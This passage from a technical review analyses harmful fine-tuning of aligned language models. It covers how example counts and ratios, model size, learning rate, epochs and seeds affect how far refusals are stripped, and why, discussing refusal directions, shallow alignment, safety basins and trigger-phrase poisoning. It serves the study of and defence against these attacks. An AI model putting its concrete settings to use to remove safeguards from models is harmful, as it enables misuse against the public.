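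Qi and colleagues fixed the number of harmful examples at 100 and added examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data for five epochs.

| Refusals added | Harmful ratio | Share of responses with the top harm rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 72.1% |
| 50 | 67% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 23.0% |

Every run had 500 harmful exposures, yet the rate fell by almost 69 points, so the count alone does not determine the harm. But this is weak evidence that the share of harmful examples matters, because the added examples were refusals, which trained the model to do the opposite of what the harmful ones taught. Adding ten refusals lowered the share by only nine points but the harm by nearly 20, which is hard to explain by dilution. The refusals also didn't cancel the harmful examples one for one, since with equal numbers of each,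 the model still gave the worst kind of response to 23% of requests, compared with 1.8% before the attack.

Murphy and colleagues kept the number of harmful examples and their 2% share fixed, but swapped the book passages for a very repetitive harmless dataset. GPT-4o mini was generally more harmful when the harmful examples were mixed with the repetitive data, while GPT-4o and two Gemini models were generally more harmful with the books. The size of the difference varied a lot between attacks. Two datasets with the same number and share of harmful examples can therefore do different amounts of damage.

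Murphy and colleagues also compared 2% harmful data with 100% on two Gemini models, which was possible because Google's service did not screen the training data. Purely harmful data did more harm to both models. The gap was around 50 percentage points (0.5 on the StrongREJECT scale) on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only about 10 to 20 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They suggest that the older model learns harmful behaviour more slowly and so benefits from more training data. If the purely harmful runs contained more harmful examples than the 2% runs, the comparison changed the count as well as the ratio, so it may not be good evidence that the ratio matters.

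The difference between the two models is easier to interpret, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was already close to the top of the scale at 2% and a higher ratio could add little. Once a model complies with nearly every request, neither the count nor the ratio of harmful examples will seem to matter.

The best-known evidence that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted malicious documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the share needed fell steeply as the models grew. They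 found the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments, in which a trigger phrase made the model comply with harmful requests.

This result supports the argument from the formula, but it covers the case where that argument is strongest. When a trigger phrase appears only in the malicious examples, the clean examples can do almost nothing to counteract what the model learns from them. Harmful fine-tuning without a trigger has to change how the model answers ordinary harmful requests, and other training examples can affect that, as the refusals did in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figure of 250 also shouldn't be applied to this kind of fine-tuning, because producing gibberish in response to a trigger is a different task from answering harmful requests well, and the models in the pretraining experiments had no earlier alignment to undo.

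The 2023 experiments on the number of examples also show that the ratio of harmful examples alone doesn't determine the harm. All the training examples were harmful, but the share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses that got the top harmfulness rating rose from 50% with 10 examples to 80% with 50.

The number of harmful examples is probably a better predictor of harm than their share when the rest of the data is unrelated to refusals and the number of epochs is fixed. The share becomes informative when the other examples include refusals, or when the number of training steps is fixed, since the share then determines how many times the model sees harmful examples. The evidence for this is suggestive but far from conclusive. A direct test would train several models, without a trigger, on the same 100 harmful examples for five epochs while varying the number of neutral examples from zero to tens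 of thousands.

If the harm depends on the number of harmful examples, as seems likely, a provider that screens customers' data should limit that number as well as the percentage. A percentage limit alone allows ten times as many harmful examples in a dataset ten times the size.

### Why the same data harms some models more than others

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate to 89% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gap may come from different training settings rather than greater fragility in GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI controlled everything about that model's fine-tuning except the data and the number of epochs.

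Heavy training hides differences in how susceptible models are. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned eight models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 25.5% before the attack and from 98% to 99.5% after it. The amount of alignment data made no visible difference, although it ranged from 70,000 to 200,000 examples in the models for which it was known. Researchers who want to compare models' susceptibility have to use an amount of harmful data that leaves some refusals intact.

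Bowen and colleagues did this with 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each one on the datasets of 5,000 examples described above, with the same learning rate, batches of 4 and five epochs. After every epoch they measured how far the StrongREJECT score had risen above its value before training. They then fitted a regression of the form

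$$\text{rise in score} = \alpha_{\text{family}} + \gamma_{\text{ratio}} + \beta \log N$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The terms $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ absorb differences between families and between harmful ratios, so $\beta$ reflects how the rise changes with size within a family. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models became more harmful from the same data.

The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.037 after one epoch and 0.063 after five (standard error 0.020, p = 0.001). If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the five-epoch estimate means that the score of a model ten times larger rises by about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 scale, with a 95% range of roughly 0.05 to 0.24. The direction of the trend is therefore much better established than its size. The true uncertainty may be somewhat greater, because the 24 models come from eight families and so are not independent.

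Bowen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Larger models may learn more from each example, whatever it teaches, or their refusals may be easier to remove. When the researchers repeated the experiment with articles biased against a politician in place of the harmful examples, larger models also picked up the bias more readily, with a $\beta$ of 0.040 after five epochs (p = 0.022). That experiment was not about removing refusals, so it favours the first explanation. A third dataset, which taught models to write insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year, showed a weaker trend in the same direction that could have been due to chance (p = 0.129).

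The remaining possibility is that some of the size trend comes from better answers, as it did with the Qwen3 models that Hossain and colleagues attacked. StrongREJECT rewards better answers as well as compliance, so a larger model's score could rise more even if the attack removed no more of its refusals. Better answers to harmful requests are still part of the danger of misuse.

After one epoch, the size trend was weaker at lower ratios of harmful data, and the interaction between size and ratio was clear (p = 0.001). By the third epoch, the interaction had almost disappeared. A plausible reason is that at 0.5%, the model has had only 25 exposures to harmful examples after one epoch, which may be too few to change even a large model much. Bowen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they tested no ratio between 0 and 0.5%.

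In Google's Gemma-2 family, larger models seemed less susceptible than smaller ones, the reverse of the overall trend. With eight families and about three sizes in each, one family could easily show a reversed slope by chance, and picking out the most extreme of eight estimates tends to exaggerate it. The reversal is probably real, because it remained after Bowen and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. One correction gave a slope of −0.063 after five epochs, as large as the overall trend but opposite in direction, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. The other gave −0.122, with a 95% range from −0.207 to −0.035.

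The reason the slope is reversed for Gemma-2 is unknown. Google may have accidentally made the larger models more robust, possibly through distillation, in which a model learns by imitating another's outputs. Alternatively, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, may be unusually vulnerable. It was more vulnerable than other models of about its size, which supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, developers can learn less from Gemma-2 about protecting large models than the reversed slope suggests.

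The study has limits beyond the small number of model families. All the open-weight runs used LoRA on compressed copies of the weights. Full fine-tuning might give a different slope, though Bowen and colleagues doubt it would differ much. The largest model had 72 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues cite an earlier study of three model sizes as part of their motivation. In one of its tests, larger models were more susceptible, but in another the largest was the least susceptible.

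Even so, the trend means that testing the smallest model in a family, which takes less compute, may understate the effect of the same harmful examples on the largest. With Gemma-2, it would have overstated the effect. A developer who wants to know how a large model responds to a given number of harmful examples probably has to test that model itself.

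## How learning rate and training duration matter

The same harmful examples can leave an aligned model almost unchanged or remove most of its refusals, depending on the learning rate and the length of training. The harm depends roughly on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, so halving the learning rate and doubling the steps does about the same damage. This approximation is inaccurate at high learning rates, which can leave the model unable to write coherently, and in long runs, where extra steps add little harm or make the answers worse.

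### A first-order estimate

At step $t$, the training program updates the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that step and $g_t$ is the gradient of the average loss on the batch. If the program draws batches at random from data with harmful ratio $r$, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t] = r\,g_h + (1-r)\,g_b$$

Here $g_h$ is the average gradient over the harmful examples and $g_b$ is the average over the harmless ones. At a harmful ratio of 2%, harmful examples have 2% of the weight in this formula, but they can account for much more than 2% of the gradient, because an aligned model assigns a low probability to compliant answers to harmful requests, and improbable text usually produces large gradients.

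Let $L_h$ be the average loss on harmful examples. It falls as compliant answers become more probable, so the size of the fall is a reasonable measure of harmful progress. For one small step, the expected fall is approximately

$$L_h(\theta_t) - L_h(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\left[\,r\,\lVert g_h\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,g_h\cdot g_b\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is never negative. The second is positive if the harmless examples push the weights in a similar direction to the harmful ones, negative if they push the other way (as refusals would), and close to zero if they have nothing to do with refusing.

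Now suppose that the learning rate stays at $\eta$ and that the expression in brackets keeps roughly the same value, $c$, for all $T$ steps. Adding up the steps gives

$$\text{harmful progress} \approx \eta\,T\,c$$

Progress therefore grows in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps. If the harmless data are unrelated to refusals, $c$ equals $r\lVert g_h\rVert^2$. Since $rT$ equals exposures divided by batch size, a run with smaller batches takes more steps for the same number of exposures and should in that case do more harm.

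Qi and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless instruction dataset. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened its refusals more. They suggest that larger, less stable updates were responsible, but the number of steps may also have contributed, because their smallest batch size (16) takes eight times as many steps per epoch as their largest (128).

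### A toy example, with and without decay

Suppose a dataset has a harmful ratio of 10%, its harmless data is unrelated to the harmful data, and $\lVert g_h\rVert^2 = 20$ for the model, so $c = 2$. Training for 100 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.002 gives an estimated progress of 0.002 × 100 × 2 = 0.4. Halving the rate and doubling the steps gives 0.001 × 200 × 2, which is also 0.4. On the same dataset, the second run takes twice as many epochs, so it has twice as many exposures to harmful examples, but each exposure moves the weights half as far.

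Most training programs raise the learning rate over the first few steps (warmup) and then lower it towards zero (decay), but papers usually report only the peak. When the rate changes, the sum of the rates at all the steps replaces $\eta T$ in the estimate. If the rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, that sum is about half the peak rate times $T$.

| Peak learning rate | Steps | Schedule | Sum of learning rates | Estimated progress |
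|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100 | Constant | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | 200 | Constant | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.002 | 100 | Straight-line decay | about 0.1 | about 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 200 | Straight-line decay | about 0.1 | about 0.2 |

Halving the learning rate and training for twice as long gives the same estimate if both runs use the same schedule. But the estimates for two runs reported with the same learning rate and number of steps can differ by a factor of two if only one run used decay.

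In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) raised the learning rate over the first 10% of each run (warmup), then lowered it along a cosine curve. If the curve ended at zero, as it usually does, the average learning rate over the run was about half the reported rate.

Learning-rate decay also makes graphs of harm against time harder to interpret. In a run with straight-line decay, the second half contributes only a quarter of the sum of the learning rates, so the harm may level off because the updates have become tiny, even if the model could still become much more harmful. A copy of the model saved after three epochs of a ten-epoch run also differs from the result of a three-epoch run. With straight-line decay, the learning rate is still at 70% of its starting value in the first case and has reached zero in the second, and the sum of the rates is 1.7 times larger for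 the saved copy.

### Where the estimate fails

The estimate treats the gradient as constant, but the gradient changes as the weights move. A model with a single weight shows two consequences. Let $x$ be the weight's distance from the value that minimises the loss, let the loss be $50x^2$, and start at $x = 1$. The gradient is $100x$, so each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - 100\eta$.

At low learning rates, the gradient shrinks as training succeeds. Twenty steps at a rate of 0.001 bring $x$ down to 0.12, and another 20 bring it to 0.01, so almost 90% of the progress happens in the first half of the run. Because of this saturation, progress is not proportional to the number of steps. The trade-off between rate and duration hardly changes, though, since 40 steps at 0.0005 bring $x$ to 0.13, about the same as 20 steps at 0.001.

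The trade-off also fails at high learning rates because of curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. At a learning rate of 0.025, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.5, so the weight jumps past its best value and lands further away every time. At half that rate, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.25 and training converges quickly. No number of steps at the higher rate gives the same result as a run at the lower one. A real model has billions of weights and many directions with different curvatures, so a rate that suits most directions can still be too high for those with the highest curvature.

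Learning rate multiplied by the number of steps can be a very poor guide to the effect of training, as experiments in a survey by Huang and colleagues show. They aligned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻³, then fine-tuned it on another 1,000 for 20 epochs at 10⁻⁵. Assuming equal batch sizes, this product was 250 times larger for the alignment training, yet fine-tuning undid much of the alignment when a large enough share of the data was harmful. Saturation probably explains much of this, since the loss was almost zero by the end of the alignment training and many of the later steps would have changed the model very little.

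The estimate also fails because of the optimiser. Rosati and colleagues used Adam, and Qi and colleagues used a close variant for Llama-2. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. A parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whether the gradient is large or small.

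Adam weakens the effect of the harmful ratio $r$. Suppose each batch holds one example, harmless examples have no gradient for some parameter, and every harmful example has the gradient $G$. The average gradient is $rG$, and its typical size (the root mean square) is $\sqrt{r}\,G$. Adam divides the first by the second, so it moves the parameter by about $\sqrt{r}$ times the learning rate. At a harmful ratio of 1%, the update is a tenth as large as with purely harmful data, while the plain update rule would make it a hundredth as large. In practice, harmless examples do have gradients, which add to the typical size, so the real effect depends on the data and may fall outside the range between these two cases.

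### Three ranges of learning rate

Rosati and colleagues published a sweep for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the 2023 model that Qi and colleagues also attacked. They fine-tuned it on harmful questions with compliant answers, then used a small classifier to estimate the probability that each of its responses to unseen questions was harmful. The harm score, which is the average of these probabilities, was 0.05 before the attack.

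| Peak learning rate (×10⁻⁵) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 (incoherent) |

The lowest learning rate had no visible effect. The score rose fivefold between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, although the first-order estimate only doubled. The estimate doubled again from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10 × 10⁻⁵, but the score stayed the same. At 50 × 10⁻⁵, the model no longer wrote coherent text.

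One likely reason for the sudden rise is that Rosati and colleagues had the model output the most probable next token every time. Under this method, a model that starts its response to a request with a refusal at 60% probability and a compliant answer at 40% will always refuse that request. If slightly more training changes the figures to 45% and 55%, it will always comply. The loss on harmful examples can therefore fall gradually while many responses switch from refusal to compliance at around the same point in training.

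The differences along the plateau are too small to distinguish from sampling error. The classifier's scores for individual responses have a standard deviation of about 0.32 in one attacked model, so the average over 300 questions has a sampling error of roughly 0.02. The score averages probabilities rather than counting refusals, so a plateau near 0.75 doesn't mean that the model refused a quarter of the requests.

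The boundaries between the ranges depend on the amount of training. Rosati and colleagues also ran attacks with 1,000 and 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. Most of these attacks lasted one epoch, so ten times the examples also meant ten times the steps. The pattern is clearer when the results are arranged by the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Peak learning rate (×10⁻⁵) | Harmful examples | Learning rate × steps, relative to the first row | Harm score |
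|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 27 | 0.73 |

All six results fit a single curve that rises and then levels off, as expected if the product of learning rate and training duration mattered most until the model saturated. This is a weak test, because no two runs have the same product and five of the six are on the plateau. The larger datasets also contained ten times as many distinct examples. But the results show that a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ can't be called safe or unsafe on its own, because at that rate the model got halfway to the plateau in a short run and reached it in a longer one.

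The position of the steep part also differs between models. In the weakest of these attacks, which used 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 0.47 and the 13-billion-parameter version scored 0.79. Four chat models from the Qwen 1.5 family scored between 0.50 and 0.72. In the heaviest attack, all six models scored between 0.73 and 0.76.

Results were similar on a different task. Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 351 examples for four epochs to continue toxic text. A separate classifier scored the model's toxicity at 0.24 before training, 0.40 after training at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 0.74 at 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.71 at 8 × 10⁻⁵.

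The effect of a learning rate doesn't transfer well between studies, however. With a 100-example attack, Qi and colleagues raised the share of responses with the top harm rating to 80%. When Rosati and colleagues copied the settings but took the harmful examples from another dataset, the harm score rose only from 0.04 to 0.06. The two studies used different measures of harm, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Rosati and colleagues suspect that the training data explains it, but they couldn't check because the original examples weren't public. A setting that does almost nothing in one experiment may therefore still be harmful in another.

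### Low rates as a protection

Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ partly because they had observed that it did not increase harm significantly but still let the model learn the harmless task, labelling the sentiment of sentences. They argue that a provider of a fine-tuning service would prefer such a rate. If a customer's task needs only small changes to the weights and removing refusals needs larger ones, the provider could choose a rate high enough for the task but too low to remove refusals.

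A low learning rate gives only limited protection, though. In the same experiments, the model still became much more harmful at the low rate as the harmful share of the data rose. Labelling sentiment is also an easy task that a language model can nearly do already, so customers with harder tasks might need a higher rate or a longer run. And capping the learning rate does little if customers can choose any number of epochs, because the extra steps can make up for the lower rate.

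Their figure of 10⁻⁵ also isn't comparable with the lowest rate in the Llama-2 sweep, because Huang and colleagues used LoRA. LoRA trains added matrices and multiplies them by a scaling factor, so a given learning rate can change the model much less, or more, than it would in full fine-tuning.

Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that keeping the learning rate, the harmful ratio and the number of epochs low limits the harm. This is only weak evidence for using low learning rates, because all three were low in the same runs and the result doesn't show how much of the protection came from the learning rate.

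### High rates and damaged models

At the highest learning rate, the model scored 0.00, compared with 0.05 for the original, because it had stopped producing meaningful sentences and the classifier detected nothing harmful in its output. The lower score doesn't mean the model had become safer. Refusal matching would have wrongly counted nearly every response as a successful attack.

Loss of fluency is the last and most obvious stage of the damage. A model can lose much of its general ability while it still writes well, and the classifier would be unlikely to detect this. Rosati and colleagues also attacked a network with random initial weights, which had no knowledge of even grammar and scored 0.00 before the attack. After training on 10,000 harmful examples at 3 × 10⁻⁵, it scored 0.86, more than any of the attacked Llama-2 models. Rosati and colleagues explain that it had learned to mimic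 the harmful text in the dataset. A model can therefore score high on this classifier without having any useful knowledge.

As a result, the sweep can't show whether damage to capability begins between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 10 × 10⁻⁵, or where in that range. Later work suggests that the damage can start well before the text breaks down. In the 2026 sweep by Hossain and colleagues, the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning had lost most of its accuracy on a general exam. Their capability check therefore in effect excludes the top of the range from their main results. But they were looking for the strongest attack, and the best score out of 40 combinations of settings doesn't show how harm changes with the learning rate alone.

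### What happens as training goes on

Huang and colleagues tracked a model's harm score during fine-tuning. On harmful data, the score rose substantially with the number of steps. On the sentiment task alone, it hardly changed. The loss on the harmful training examples fell as well, and so did the loss on harmful examples that the model had never trained on, so it was learning to comply in general and not just memorising the answers in the file. (The survey is inconsistent about the data, since the text mentions a harmful ratio of 10% but the caption describes purely harmful data.)

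Qi and colleagues measured harm after different numbers of epochs. The table gives the share of responses with the top harm rating for an attack designed to weaken refusals with 10 training examples.

| Model | Before | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo changed little at first and then very quickly. Training it for five epochs instead of three increased the harm almost sevenfold. Llama-2 changed much sooner. Each batch held all 10 examples, so each epoch was a single update, and after three updates the model gave the most harmful kind of response to more than half of the requests.

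The table also shows that comparing models after a fixed training duration can be misleading. Llama-2 looks far more vulnerable after three epochs, but GPT-3.5 Turbo does after ten. Neither ranking is good evidence of how strongly the models were originally aligned, since their training settings may have differed.

With 100 explicitly harmful examples, the same researchers found that the number of epochs made little difference. The step counts help explain why this result differs from those in the table. For Llama-2, with batches of 10, one epoch on 100 examples takes 10 steps, as many as ten epochs on 10 examples. Most of the increase in harmfulness had therefore probably happened by the end of the first epoch on the larger dataset, so later epochs added little. This comparison is rough because the two attacks used different kinds of data.

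A plateau can therefore occur because the loss on the harmful examples is close to zero, the score has reached its practical maximum, or the schedule has reduced the learning rate to almost nothing. A longer run would have left the result unchanged only in the first two cases.

### When more training reduces the score

Llama-2's rate in the table fell from 72.1% after five epochs to 68.2% after ten. With 330 requests, each figure has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so the drop could be chance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that such a drop can be real in *HarmRLVR*, where the success rate of supervised harmful fine-tuning peaked early and then declined. They attribute the decline to overfitting. Qi and colleagues give a similar explanation for why extra epochs didn't always increase harm when they fine-tuned on harmless instruction data.

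An overfitted model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse at everything else. It may answer an unseen request with text that suits one of the training requests, or with a short, generic imitation of the training answers. A judge that checks whether the response helps will then rate it lower, even though the model has not started refusing again.

A made-up example shows how this can happen with the StrongREJECT score. Suppose that after two epochs a model refuses 10% of requests and its other answers average 0.9 for quality, so its overall score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After eight epochs it refuses 2%, but the average quality has dropped to 0.7, so the score is 0.98 × 0.7, or about 0.69. The score falls even though the model complies more often. Researchers need to report the refusal rate separately, preferably with a measure of capability, to distinguish this from a recovery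 of refusals.

Harm can peak partway through training, so the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) is not necessarily the most harmful. A study that tests only the final checkpoint of a long run may understate the risk, because someone who holds the weights can keep any checkpoint from the run. Liu and colleagues accounted for this by scoring each run at its most harmful epoch.

Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint, by contrast, tends to overstate the harm. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally harmful and each measured score has a random error of 0.03, roughly what Souly and colleagues' margin for the full StrongREJECT set implies. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.05 too high on average. In practice the errors are partly correlated because all the checkpoints answer the same requests, so the bias should be smaller. Researchers can remove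 it by choosing the checkpoint using one set of requests and reporting its score on another.

### What a single run leaves uncertain

Sampling error measures how much a model's results might vary with different test requests, but not how much they might vary if someone repeated the training. A random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices, typically determines the order of the training examples and the initial values of any added matrices. Two runs with different seeds can therefore produce different weights even if every other setting is the same.

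Rosati and colleagues used the seed 42 for all their main results. They tried two other seeds only on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat to which they had applied their own defence. After an attack with 1,000 examples at 8 × 10⁻⁵, the harm scores for the three seeds were 0.13, 0.11 and 0.79. With 10,000 examples, they were 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77. Depending on the seed, a researcher who ran only one could conclude that the defence had worked almost perfectly or that it had failed.

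These figures are uncertain. For seed 17, the table shows the defence failing against both attacks, but the paper's text says it held at this learning rate for up to three epochs. The defence was also unusually sensitive to its own training settings, so the spread may be much wider than for an ordinary aligned model.

The undefended model has one run per setting. Seeds probably matter least on the plateau, where all nine runs at learning rates between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 10 × 10⁻⁵ scored between 0.72 and 0.77. They could matter a great deal between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, where the score rose by an average of 0.03 for each increase of 0.1 × 10⁻⁵. If a different seed had the same effect as a 10% change in the learning rate, a score near the middle of that range would move by almost 0.09. The exact learning rate at which an aligned model starts to lose its refusals is therefore one of the least certain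 results in these experiments, and a provider that set a limit just below it would be relying on a single run.

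## Why little data is enough, and why harmless data can weaken refusals

A few harmful examples can greatly weaken refusals, probably because refusing is a narrow behaviour. It depends heavily on the first words of a response and on a small part of the model's internal computation, so examples about very different requests all weaken the same mechanism. Harmless data can weaken it too, usually much more slowly. Researchers disagree about whether this is a serious risk or mostly a result of poor training settings.

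### Why harmful examples add up

Training on ten examples can remove refusals in general only if it also changes how the model responds to requests the examples don't cover. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in an aligned Llama-2-7B. Training on harmful data lowered the model's loss on unseen harmful examples, while training on a sentiment task alone raised it slightly.

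Applying the first-order estimate to a pair of examples shows what this implies. Let $g_s$ be the gradient from a training example $s$, and $g_u$ the gradient that an unseen example $u$ would give. One step on $s$ changes the loss on $u$ by approximately

$$L_u(\theta-\eta g_s)-L_u(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_u\cdot g_s$$

If the two examples had unrelated gradients, the product would be close to zero and training on one would barely change the loss on the other. Since the loss on unseen examples fell, the gradients of different harmful examples must point in similar directions on average, so training on ten of them is a bit like taking the same step ten times. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for refusals, where a single example was enough to find the gradient that preserves them.

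Huang and colleagues call a step along the harmful gradient a "harmful perturbation" and treat it as the root cause of lost refusals. This is close to saying that training on harmful answers makes them more likely, and it doesn't explain why the gradients point in similar directions.

### The first few words of a response

The answers in harmful examples don't begin with a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they gave the unaligned base model the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, its rate of harmful responses dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the rate dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught these models how a refusal continues,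 so alignment training could produce nearly all the visible safety just by making the opening likely.

To see whether alignment had done much more than that, they compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions move further apart. It was far larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, so once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

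Ordinary alignment methods do little to train a model to stop a harmful answer once it has begun. People who write example refusals don't start them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that would be penalized.

This helps explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the target token is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives that token. Suppose an aligned model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001 and a typical later token 0.8. Training then pushes up the first token's score with a strength of 0.999 and the later token's with 0.2. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss, the gradients and the resulting changes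 in the model were largest at the first few tokens. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The first-words account has gaps. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard alignment method with one that presents the training data in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe response, the average suppression of unsafe text was 3.3 on the paper's scale with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. So the depth of alignment depends on the training method, and even the standard method had some effect beyond the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that an internal signal of harmfulness becomes clearer as a harmful answer goes on. The signal apparently still separates harmful text from harmless text long after the point where the model would normally refuse, and the first-words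 account doesn't explain why it has so little effect on the model's output.

### A narrow internal feature

A second explanation concerns the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found one pattern of activations in each of several chat models that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests that they had nearly always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

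If refusals of malware, fraud and hate speech all depend on one feature, then training that weakens the feature for one kind of request weakens it for the others. That fits the 2023 finding by Yang and colleagues that models complied with requests in categories of harm absent from their training data. A single shared feature would also explain why LoRA removes refusals so well, since a low-rank change to the weights can be enough to alter a low-dimensional feature.

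Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a distinct direction for each, though the directions shared a common core. Those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals based on missing information or ability. *Minionese* (2026) reviews evidence that many directions can control refusal, and that recognising harm is separable from refusing. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

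Fine-tuning may also leave a model's ability to recognise harm mostly intact. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content, and concludes that training shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. Experiments that switch a feature on and off show that it can control refusals, but not that fine-tuning removes refusals by weakening it.

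### A limited region around the released weights

Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, asked how far the weights can move before refusals fail. They found a "safety basin", a region around the released weights in which the model stays about as safe as before. The basin appeared with refusal matching and with a classifier, and on two sets of harmful requests. *AsFT* (2025) defines it formally as the set of changes that satisfy

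$$S(\theta+\alpha\hat d_1+\beta\hat d_2)\le S_{\text{threshold}},\qquad |\alpha|\le\epsilon_1,\;|\beta|\le\epsilon_2$$

Here $S$ is usually the attack success rate, $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$ are random directions of length 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the distances moved along them.

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's weights. Refusals disappeared while general usefulness was declining only slowly. Among their fine-tuned models, those whose weights had changed more also tended to be less safe. Refusals seem to be more easily disrupted by changes to the weights than most of the model's other abilities.

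However, a region can look wide in every random direction and still be very narrow in the one direction that training follows. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a random direction has a component of only about 1/84,000 of its length (one divided by the square root of 7 billion) along any particular direction.

The published figures suggest that fine-tuning can remove refusals with a much smaller change to the weights than random noise needs. If Qi, Panda and colleagues used an Adam-type optimiser, as is standard, their six updates at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ moved each parameter by at most about 0.00012. The noise that removed refusals in Kim and colleagues' test had a standard deviation of 0.004 per parameter, more than 30 times as much. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the basin mostly reflects how well the model tolerates random changes. Explaining why a handful of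 examples can take the model out of the basin requires an account of the direction of the change, such as those based on the first words or the internal feature.

### Little alignment data, much pretraining data

Ji and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that further training weakens alignment more than pretrained behaviour because alignment uses far less data. They treat the model as a compressor of text. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so a model compresses a dataset well if it gives that dataset high probability. Their theory predicts that, under further training, compression of each earlier dataset changes inversely with its size, so it worsens far more for the small alignment dataset than for the huge pretraining corpus. They call this elasticity, because the model springs back towards its pretrained behaviour, and they found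 the effect stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

That agrees with Bowen and colleagues' finding that the same harmful examples usually did more damage to larger models. However, the theory makes an assumption about how the training data are distributed, and Ji and colleagues didn't test it over the whole of pretraining and alignment. They also don't establish how much data a model needs before elasticity appears. The theory alone doesn't explain why six updates on harmful examples should do more damage than hundreds on harmless ones, since both disturb the model.

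These accounts are compatible. Alignment data may be too scarce to change more than the openings of responses, that change may work through a narrow feature, and the basin may be the observable result. No experiment has yet shown how much each contributes.

### Training with no harmful examples

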